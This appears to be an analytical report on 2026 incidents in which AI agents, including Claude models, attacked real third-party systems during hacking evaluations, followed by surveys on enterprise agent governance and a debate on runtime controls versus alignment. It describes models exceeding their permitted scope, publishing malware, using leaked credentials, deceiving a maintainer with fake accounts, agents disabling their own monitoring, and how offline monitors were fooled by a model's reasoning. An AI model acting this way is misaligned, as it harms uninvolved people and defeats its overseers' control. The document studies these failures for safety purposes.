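The same partner, a testing company called Irregular, had built the environment for all four. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. No model had to break out of the environment to get online, but the four behaved quite differently once they were there.

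During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the website of a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional one. It had failed against the intended target for most of the session. The model recognised that the company was real but reasoned that it must be part of the exercise because the model could reach it. It downloaded user records and, in the run that Anthropic studied most closely, deleted a user's account. In July, Anthropic had reported access to several hundred rows of live data but hadn't mentioned the deletion.

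Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to some partners without its usual safeguards against hacking, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It spent most of its nearly 1,900 actions trying to get the account it needed, and at one point looked for money to buy a phone number. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's leaked credentials to enter its database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet was simulated.

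The environment automatically shut down the machine that an internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, was targeting. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was a replica. It then attacked neighbouring systems and got into one. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

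In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command for doing so failed because of another configuration error. The model tried seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when it had used up its token budget.

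A working way to quit the task might have prevented that. Anthropic tested this by giving the internal research model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model's target disappeared, the model abandoned the task within four turns every time. When the replay started later, with the model already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it did so within ten turns only 40% of the time. Any platform team could give its agents such a command with little effort.

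### From an operational failure to two alignment faults

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.) The models had been told that there was no internet, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they found as simulated. Anthropic also cautiously noted that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped.

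This view didn't last long. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had named two alignment problems. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. The company now blames biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, which means being willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

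The best evidence of biased reasoning is that Mythos 5 could evidently recognize results from real systems, but not while it was working on the task. Anthropic took the results that the model had received from its tools and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of it. The copies judged 79% of them to have come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled such evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

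The evidence of recklessness is more worrying. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the systems were real. With those signs, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without them. Telling the model outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

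Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, so further signs of this did not change its behavior, but evidence about permission did. In the unedited replays, it engaged with the company's website about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, nearly all of it reading only. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero.

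A company can't rely only on a clear instruction in the prompt, because instructions become less effective as a run continues. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5, immediately before its next action, to touch only the systems named in its task, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the action, it stopped in 40%. These runs lasted for hundreds or thousands of turns, over which a network block does not weaken.

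The internal research model stopped partly by luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. In July, Anthropic had been encouraged to see the newest model behave best, but that pattern rested on a single lucky run.

Replays are imperfect evidence. In the longer ones, another model invents the tools' responses, and the replayed model may just be continuing the bad behaviour already in its transcript. Models also graded most of the answers. Anthropic tried to read Mythos 5's internal activity more directly and found faint signs of doubts the model hadn't written down, but it treats these as inconclusive. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

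*Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an article on the technology news site The Next Web, puts more weight on the infrastructure. It describes the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four independent model failures, because one partner built every environment. That is a fair account of how the connection came to be open, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 behaved in much the same way in someone else's environment, where the connection was open on purpose.

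### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of one of the institute's hacking exercises. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had switched off the safeguards against hacking and deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard practice at the time.

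*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that those affected included the maintainer of a GitHub software project, whom the model pressured using fake accounts while trying to spread malware. When the maintainer issued a warning, Mythos 5 replied, "I don't think your warning is fair."

AISI's figure was nine runs in 43, or 21%, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first review. The exercises were different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but AISI's gives a better idea of what Mythos 5 does with a hacking task and an open connection that wasn't the result of a vendor's mistake.

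### Whether newer models do better

Anthropic built simulations of the incidents to find out whether its other models would behave like Mythos 5. In one, the model gets a hacking exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted scope. Severe actions include planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In another, the model gets an ordinary software task that it can't complete without testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest.

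| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but in the hacking exercise they did no better than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The rates come from 150 runs, so differences of about ten points could partly be chance. Still, the first column shows no sign of steady progress from one generation to the next, while the second does, apart from Mythos 5. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 performed worst in every replication, although its chart shows that Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often.

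These rates are probably higher than a company would see in normal use, because an automated auditor ran the simulations and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Also, every time a model took a severely harmful action, it had first written that something about the situation was fake. This was correct, since everything was simulated. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. A model that is careful only when it thinks the situation is real might be acceptable if it could reliably tell real situations from simulated ones, but Mythos 5 couldn't during the PyPI incident.

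Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight models in the table carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating did so in 38% of runs. In such tasks, a model can score well without doing the work as intended. OpenAI lists this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, among the causes of the real attack. The test environment was the same for every model, so the training must account for the difference. This experiment included a badly trained model for comparison, which the prompt injection experiments described earlier did not, but it didn't vary the runtime controls.

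Anthropic couldn't find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it now calls it a mistake to have left out early exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries. In one such exercise, the task is impossible and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version of the model with the exercises and one without, and suspected that the exercises made the model lazy. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but Anthropic chose it because employees found it much more usable.

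A later experiment supports this. Anthropic resumed Mythos 5's training from a midway point with more of these exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic ran several existing monitors over the transcripts of the first three incidents. It doesn't use auto mode or its anti-hacking classifiers during cybersecurity tests, because they raise too many alarms when a model has been legitimately told to hack.

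| Control | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers against hacking | Would have blocked the session | Would have blocked the session | Would have blocked the session |
| Auto mode | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have blocked 55% of actions | Would have blocked 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

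The first row is less impressive than it looks. The classifiers reacted to the instructions because these described a hacking exercise, so they would have prevented the incidents by blocking the tests altogether. That is the right result for a customer with no legitimate reason to hack anything, but it doesn't show whether the classifiers can distinguish an attack on a permitted target from an attack on an uninvolved third party.

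In replays, when auto mode, the monitor in Anthropic's coding agent, blocked Opus 4.7, the model generally stopped attacking the real company. Mythos 5 often tried something similar, which auto mode also blocked. Auto mode blocked almost nothing the internal research model did, possibly because its run looked like an ordinary exercise, which Anthropic had instructed auto mode not to block.

The offline monitor failed because it read Mythos 5's reasoning as well as its actions. The reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, and the monitor in effect picked up the same bias and classified the actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the prompts, the tool calls and their results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%.

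Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which may be why it did so much better on the same transcript. But at least one monitor should see the agent's reasoning. The offline monitor caught the internal research model only because that model wrote down that it had done harm. A company that can afford it should probably run one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that doesn't, and investigate when they disagree.

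Anthropic also reports that its new monitors, which block an action before it runs, reliably catch the behavior seen in these incidents. It gives no detection rate, and it built the monitors after the incidents to catch this kind of failure, so how well they would catch new kinds is unknown.

### What the laboratories changed

Anthropic began some of the changes it lists before it knew about these incidents. In early April it started a company-wide effort to improve security. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also moved from training new models to working on safeguards and security. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so a program can contact an outside address only if somebody has allowed it. By early summer, most teams had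 met the conditions for returning to their previous work.

This effort didn't prevent the incidents. Anthropic admits that it missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. A default block on Anthropic's clusters can't stop a connection in someone else's environment. Companies whose agents run on a vendor's infrastructure have the same gap.

After the incidents, Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and added a live classifier that looks for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is stricter than auto mode, which lets the agent try something else. Anthropic also searched its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox tooling to reach something off limits. It did find several configuration errors that models had used,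 but none led to a break-in elsewhere.

Partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to a set of practices that Anthropic also follows internally. Tests run without internet access by default, and the tester confirms this before every evaluation. The tester also checks that the task has a solution. The prompt must state what is in scope as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claim that there is no internet. The instruction still applies if somebody has made a mistake with the network, whereas a false claim gives the model a reason to doubt everything it finds. AISI has also stopped allowing internet access by default in its cyber tests.

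Anthropic had also begun repairing the model's training in April. It had been creating training tasks faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating or had no honest solution. It stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them, and put those back only after somebody had fixed them. After the incidents, it paused the riskier tasks again for several weeks. Some flawed tasks had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, as tends to happen when most alarms are false. Anthropic is also expanding the exercises it left out of Mythos 5.

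OpenAI made changes on both sides too. It isolated its test environments more strictly and now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. People responding to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A fast agent can do a lot in that time, and OpenAI says it eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown. In training, it is rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken and teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. At the end of August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results, was still on hold.

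### Later disclosures and outside checks

OpenAI kept finding cases and had published 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). A laboratory that searches harder will find more cases, so the counts of 19 at OpenAI and four at Anthropic don't show whose models are safer.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". The delay would be serious even if the agent had done no damage, because an organisation can't replace its credentials or check its records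 until it knows about a break-in. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations within a week of finding its first three incidents, but the January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) covers two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring.

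Outsiders have been able to check only some of this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the Hugging Face incident and say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Two of them are from METR and the third is from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Six days is short for an incident that involved many agents and months of earlier training. AISI published its own investigation of the Mythos 5 tests in October, on the same day that Anthropic published its investigation.

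Anthropic's four incidents have had less outside scrutiny so far. By September, the company had signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR had published no findings by early December. Irregular told Axios in July that its own investigation was still under way (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

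In October, METR published a separate review that readers could easily mistake for the incident review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of a general risk report, using only that report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but redacted nothing. For the four incidents, Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run so that others can test its analysis. It has withheld the transcripts of the other runs, citing the privacy of the organisations its models attacked.

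## What practitioner surveys report

Anthropic could search its own transcripts for incidents, but most companies that deploy agents have published nothing comparable. The main evidence about these companies comes from surveys of their staff. Technology companies with something to sell, including Google, which runs DORA, paid for all the surveys discussed here.

### Perforce's State of DevOps survey

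Perforce sells tools for building and managing software, including Puppet, which automates server configuration. The research firm Panterra surveyed 820 people for Perforce in November and December 2025. According to Perforce (2026), 54% had C-level titles, such as chief technology officer, and another 26% were vice-presidents, heads or directors. All respondents had some influence over purchases. Executives probably know whether their company has a policy on agents, but may be unaware of credentials that an agent can find in a forgotten file.

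Perforce's *State of DevOps Report: Platform Engineering Edition 2026* reports that 66% of organisations use AI in infrastructure work. Puppet's *From Experimentation to Autonomy* (2026) gives examples: checking infrastructure code, setting up servers, managing compliance policies, and detecting drift, where a system's settings no longer match what the team specified. A company whose model only comments on configuration files would count, so the share that lets an agent change anything may be much lower. Perforce puts the share with "fully autonomous" AI at 31%.

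In February, Perforce reported that 39% of organisations had full automated audit trails. A July press release from Perforce (2026) put the figure at 52%, based on the same respondents, but omitted that this figure applies only to organisations with an internal developer platform. Puppet's *State of DevOps Report* (2026) includes that condition. For the sample as a whole, 39% is the better figure.

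### Why 94% trust doesn't show that governance works

Puppet's *Trust Is an Outcome* (2026) reports that 94% of organisations with formal governance trust AI, compared with 51% of those with ad hoc governance. The published summaries don't give the size of either group or the wording of the question. "Trust" seems to mean confidence in what the AI produces, because Perforce's press release uses "confidence in AI outputs" for other figures that Puppet reports as trust. An executive who expects a model to write correct server settings could therefore count as trusting AI, even if they would never let it delete a disk.

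Puppet writes that formal governance "produces" higher trust. The survey can't show this, because it compares different companies at a single point in time. A company whose first AI projects went well has a reason to expand them and write formal rules for them, so trust may come before governance.

Good engineering could also lead to both. Suppose 100 companies have strong engineering teams and 100 have weak ones. AI works better at the strong companies because their tests catch its mistakes, so 95% of them trust it, compared with 45% of the weak ones. Governance makes no difference to trust in either group, but 90 of the strong companies have formal governance and only 10 of the weak ones do. The share of companies that trust AI would then be:

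- with formal governance: (90 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.45) / 100 = 90%
- with ad hoc governance: (10 × 0.95 + 90 × 0.45) / 100 = 50%

That is a gap of 40 points, almost as large as Perforce's, with no effect from governance at all.

The same person answered both questions, and an executive who rates the company's governance generously will probably rate its AI generously too. Puppet's *About the Research* (2026) acknowledges that the results rest on self-reported practices and perceptions.

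Governance may still increase trust. Perforce could test this by surveying the same companies again after some have adopted formal rules. Better still, a large company could introduce the rules in randomly chosen teams first and compare those teams with the rest.

Even then, the trust might not be warranted. Perforce's published results don show whether it is, because they don't compare each company's confidence with how often its AI makes mistakes or causes harm. Before his agent deleted the database, Jer Crane of PocketOS believed it had no permission to do so. A formal policy could even make people too trusting, if they assume somebody else has made an agent safe and so check its work less.

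Puppet's *Governance Becomes Software* (2026) reports mature governance at 79% of companies with mature platform engineering and 14% of those without. In February, Perforce had used governance to help define a mature DevOps organisation. If it defined platform maturity in a similar way for this comparison, some of the gap results from the definition.

### The other surveys

Platform Engineering, the community site, surveyed 518 practitioners for Volume 4 of its *State of Platform Engineering Report*, which Broadcom sponsored. Of those surveyed, 94% consider AI critical or important to the future of platform engineering. This figure is unrelated to Perforce's 94%, and Platform Engineering's announcement overstates it by dropping "or important". Three-quarters of organisations host AI workloads or are preparing to, a figure that counts plans as well as current use. Nearly 30% of platform teams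 don't measure their success at all, so they would struggle to show whether a new control had helped.

DORA's 2025 survey is much larger, with responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals, and its report also draws on more than 100 hours of qualitative data (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, 2025). DORA published another report in May 2026, but it covers the return on investment from AI, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026).

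DORA's *Survey Questions* shows that DORA counts any set of capabilities shared by several applications as a platform, even if no dedicated team runs it. This broad definition helps explain why 90% of organisations have one. DORA also found that AI adoption strongly improved organisational performance where the platform was good, but had a negligible effect where it was poor. This supports Perforce's view that platforms matter, but it concerns performance, not whether companies can control their agents.

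Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, published two survey reports in 2026. *The pulse of agentic AI* (Dynatrace, 2026) covers people already working on agents, and the other report (Dynatrace, 2026) covers people in platform engineering, site reliability and IT operations. The reports shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other, because their samples may overlap. Both surveys had exactly 919 respondents, used the same research firm and took place at about the same time. As described, the samples can't be identical, because the survey on agents included companies with revenue of $100 million to $499 million, while the other required at least $500 million.

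The Cloud Security Alliance ran four surveys about agents, each for a different security vendor. Each vendor paid for its survey and helped write the questions, and the Alliance analysed the answers.

| Survey | Paid for by | When | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of DevOps | Perforce | November–December 2025 | 820, mostly executives |
| State of Platform Engineering, Volume 4 | Broadcom | 2025 | 518 practitioners |
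| DORA | Google | 2025 | Nearly 5,000 technology professionals |
| Dynatrace on agents | Dynatrace | November–December 2025 | 919 leaders working on agents |
| Dynatrace on platforms | Dynatrace | October 2025–January 2026 | 919 IT leaders and managers |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Strata Identity | September–October 2025 | 285 IT and security professionals |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity | September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals |
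| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security | January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Aembit | January 2026 | 228 IT and security professionals |

### How many organisations give agents real permissions

In the Aembit survey, 85% of organisations used agents in production. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that those agents interact with cloud infrastructure at 44% of organisations and with development or delivery pipelines at 35%. These figures would include an agent that only reads a server's status. None of the surveys reports how many companies let an agent change or delete production data, the most relevant figure for a case like PocketOS.

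In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026), 74% of respondents agree that agents often receive more access than they need, yet 57% have moderate or high confidence that their own organisation's agents have appropriate access. These figures add up to 131%, so at least 31% of respondents must hold both views.

Estimates of autonomy differ mainly because surveys define it differently. Perforce's figure for fully autonomous AI is 31%, while the Token survey's is 13%. In the Token survey, 53% chose an intermediate answer, in which agents act alone on low-risk tasks and people review the riskier ones. A company whose agent corrects server settings by itself but needs approval to delete a database could be counted in both Perforce's 31% and the Token survey's 53%.

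Dynatrace reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions, but only 47% of respondents list human review of outputs among their validation methods. These figures are hard to reconcile unless respondents counted other kinds of checking as verification. The 69% figure also doesn't measure how carefully people checked. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve more than 90% of its requests, and a survey could count each approval as a verified decision.

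### How many can list their agents

In the Strata survey, only 21% of organisations had a real-time registry of their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that another 32% kept records that weren't updated in real time, so about half had some kind of list. They most often kept it in a custom or standalone database. Of all respondents, 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in every environment.

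Many agents don't have identities of their own. In the Aembit survey, 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents, 31% let agents act under a person's identity, and only 36% gave agents dedicated identities like the ones Microsoft and Google sell. Many used more than one method.

*The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that 82% of organisations in the Token survey had discovered, in the past year, at least one agent or workflow that security or IT didn't know about. The title of the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) presents this figure as the share of organisations that currently have unknown agents. If Ruth's company found Tom's email agent in March and registered it the next day, the company would count towards the 82% even though it now knows about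 the agent.

In the same survey, 68% said they had strong visibility into their agents. At least half of the respondents must therefore have said this despite finding an unknown agent in the past year. Some may have been right, since a company that searches properly will find more agents and end up with a better list. But 41% had found unknown agents several times, which suggests that one search isn't enough.

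The companies may not be counting the same things. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprises Are in a “Time-to-Trust” Phase* (2026) notes confusion over what qualifies as an autonomous agent. One company might list every chatbot with a search tool, while another might list only programs that can change its systems.

### Who owns agent governance

No single team governs AI agents. The Aembit survey has one question on who decides how agents log in and what they can access, and another on who is responsible when an agent does something unintended.

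| Team | Decides on access | Responsible for an unintended action |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 28% | 28%, combined with IT |
| IT | 19% | Included above |
| Development or engineering | 21% | 25% |
| Identity and access management | 9% | Not reported |
| Business or product owners | Not reported | 18% |
| Unsure | Not reported | 15% |

Security and IT teams decide on access at 47% of organisations but are responsible for an agent's mistakes at only 28%. Some companies therefore seem to let one team grant permissions and hold another responsible for what the agent does. This could lead to excessive access, because the team that grants it doesn't have to deal with the consequences.

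Platform teams don't appear in these results as a separate group. Respondents might count them as engineering or IT, depending on the company. Perforce does report a figure for them in Puppet's *Avoiding Fragmentation* (2026), but only for companies with immature platform engineering. Platform or DevOps teams govern AI at 7% of those companies, leadership does at 21%, and responsibility is spread across teams at 47%. Puppet writes that the platform share "drops" to 7% but doesn't give the figure for mature companies.

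Platform teams do some of the work of governing AI, regardless of who is responsible for it. Dynatrace's *How to tackle platform engineering’s biggest challenges in 2026* reports that 52% of platform engineers spend time monitoring AI tools for data security, performance and accuracy.

Individual agents often lack an owner too. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), only 15% of respondents to the Zenity survey said more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Only 31% of organisations had formally adopted a policy on agents. Perforce's figures imply that formal governance is much more common. Overall confidence in AI was 77% in its survey, and if every company had either formal or ad hoc governance, about 60% must have had formal governance to produce that average. The executives Perforce surveyed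 may have counted general AI rules that don't mention agents as formal governance.

### How many have had an incident

The Alliance published two surveys within five days of each other. In the Zenity survey, 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year, compared with 65% in the Token survey.

The 18-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, which would rarely produce a gap of more than 7 points between random samples of these sizes. Incidents may have become more common in the two to four months between the surveys, but that would explain the whole gap only if about a third of the companies that had avoided an incident by autumn had their first one by January. Halamish and Tokarev did find a rise in public cases from December, but such a large increase seems unlikely in so short a time. Differences in wording or in who answered probably explain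 much of the gap. The Token release refers to "AI agent-related incidents", which could include a broken workflow that a respondent to the Zenity survey wouldn't have called a security incident.

Every organisation in the Token survey that reported an incident also reported some business impact. This is probably because people don't remember or report harmless incidents.

Together, the two percentages represent about 480 respondents who reported an incident in roughly a year. Halamish and Tokarev found only 344 public cases relevant to companies worldwide in almost three years. Either most incidents stay private or respondents used the word "incident" very loosely, and both are probably true to some extent.

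The Zenity survey also covered agents that exceed their intended permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) gives the example of a procurement agent that should only suggest suppliers but emails one to ask for a quote. Such violations happened "occasionally or sometimes" at 53% of organisations and never at 8%. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, used these results to claim that violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". He seems to have counted everyone who didn't answer "never", which may include people who answered "rarely" or didn't know.

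Few companies automatically block an agent that exceeds its scope. In the Token survey, 11% do, while 38% require a person's approval and 24% log the action. In the Zenity survey, 58% of organisations took at least five hours to detect and respond to an incident, whereas PocketOS's agent deleted the database in nine seconds.

### Trust in the model or in the controls

None of these surveys separates trust in a model from trust in the controls around it. DORA asked people "how much did you trust the quality of AI-generated output at work?", with answers from "Not at all" to "A great deal". Somebody could answer "A lot" because the model is good, tests catch its mistakes, or they only use it for easy tasks. Perforce's question about trust probably has the same problem. The Alliance's questions about visibility and access are only about the controls.

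In the Aembit survey, 81% agreed that prompt manipulation could make an agent reveal credentials, so most respondents don't expect the model to resist every attack. In the Dynatrace survey, 55% said an agent needs accurate or reliable outputs before it can move from a pilot into production, and 44% said it needs adequate monitoring and controls. Respondents could choose both. But accuracy isn't the same as alignment, since an agent can write correct code and still delete a database that nobody asked it to touch.

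Perforce's 94% figure therefore can't show that governance is replacing alignment. Executives who trust AI more once they have formal governance may have stopped worrying about the model, or they may have used the governance process to choose a better one. The survey doesn't distinguish between these explanations, which would have opposite effects on the demand for alignment.

In the Strata survey, 40% of organisations were increasing their identity and security budgets to accommodate agents, and 22% were moving funds from other areas of security. Moving funds could weaken a company's other defences, but it wouldn't reduce alignment research, which these companies mostly don't fund.

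In a future survey, researchers could ask companies about their behaviour instead of their trust, such as whether they rejected a model in the past year because of its safety results, and whether they switched to a less safe model after buying better controls. If companies with strong controls were less likely to reject a model and more likely to make that switch, this would be some evidence that they had started to expect less from the laboratories.

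## Whether runtime governance complements or displaces alignment

The surveys don't show whether companies expect less of a model once they have good controls around it. Some researchers and executives argue that companies should. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish two kinds of safety work. "Downstream" safety means assessing a system where people use it, as engineers do when they test a self-driving car against particular roads, speed limits and weather. "Upstream" safety concerns questions about the model that don't depend on any one use, such as whether it could evade human control. Runtime governance is mostly downstream work, and model-level alignment is mostly upstream.

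### The case for putting safety in the deployment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for defences downstream of the model in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They use phishing as an example, writing that "phishing emails are just regular emails". A typical one mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. A model that refused all such requests would also refuse to write ordinary marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences where the attacker uses the email, such as scanners and lists of malicious addresses.

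The same reasoning applies to some of what agents do. If a bank employee asks an agent to summarise a customer's file, the agent may not be able to tell whether the employee has a good reason to see it, but the bank's access system can check.

But the essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think its argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and prompt injection. Nobody misused the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, and it had enough context to know that the deletion wasn't part of its task. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a short reply to the essay, argues that some safeguards work best in the model and others in the deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of that, since they deny that aligning models is useless.

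Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that "marginal investments in control are more likely to be effective" than investments in alignment. This is a claim about where additional investment should go, which is weaker than claiming that control is enough. They describe the security of AI agents as an unsolved problem. They also admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, which is a problem for their position because controls help only if companies install them. They recommend funding research, as well as work to turn known techniques into usable tools and to change companies so that they adopt them.

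The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* attributes a stronger thesis to Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier work, "that control (without alignment) is sufficient to mitigate risk", and rejects it. The dispute stems from a disagreement about how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet and objects to treating it as a separate species, while the AI Futures Project takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously. Outside controls look much more dependable if the people designing them are at least as clever as the AI they are trying to contain.

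In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), draws on corporate security to propose treating a model as companies treat a powerful employee, who might make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control. Engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to particular code, but they can't trace a model's behaviour to particular training data, so he thinks a provider's assurances are not enough. He wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The model's maker would supply the intelligence, and the company using it would decide what the model may access. He cites a security principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to tamper with the mechanisms that enforce its permissions.

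Nadella is also wary of relying on monitors, because a company can end up using one opaque model to check another. He concludes that the most trustworthy system is the one that "enables us to trust the model the least".

This is hard to fault as a way to design a system, but the comparison with employees supports alignment more than he allows. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026), commenting on a talk that Nadella gave in Sydney in November, recommends adopting AI "the way a bank hires: identity first, authority scoped, everything logged". But banks also check references before they let anyone in, and they would not hire a known embezzler even if they had good payment approvals.

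Nadella says he is "setting aside the hard problem of alignment", yet he calls the ability to inspect a model's written reasoning non-negotiable. Training largely determines whether that reasoning is readable and whether it is honest, and he admits that nobody yet knows how to make it consistently faithful.

Petr Svoboda, who founded the software delivery platform CodeNOW, argues more bluntly in TechFinitive's *Platform engineering stops being a DevEx project when AI starts shipping code* that agents pursue their objective "using whatever the platform allows". A developer who thinks a deployment looks wrong can ask somebody, but Svoboda expects an agent to proceed. He wants platform teams to write one set of rules for people, pipelines and agents, and the platform to enforce them automatically because human reviewers can't keep up with the volume.

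Agents can respond to stated limits as well as enforced ones. In Anthropic's replays, Opus 4.7 was much less likely to engage with a real company's website when given a notice that access was not permitted, even though the network allowed the same access as before. Platform teams would still be wise to plan as though only enforced limits work.

### What rules and containment miss

*AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives a clear example of safety that doesn't depend on the model. If engineers build a system that can only output "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", the worst it can do is give the wrong label, regardless of the model's capability or internal reasoning.

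The hot dog classifier also can't do much else. Ruth's agent is useful because it can read a schema, write SQL and run it, and each of those permissions gives it another way to do damage. The more work a company wants from an agent, the less tightly it can restrict what the agent can do.

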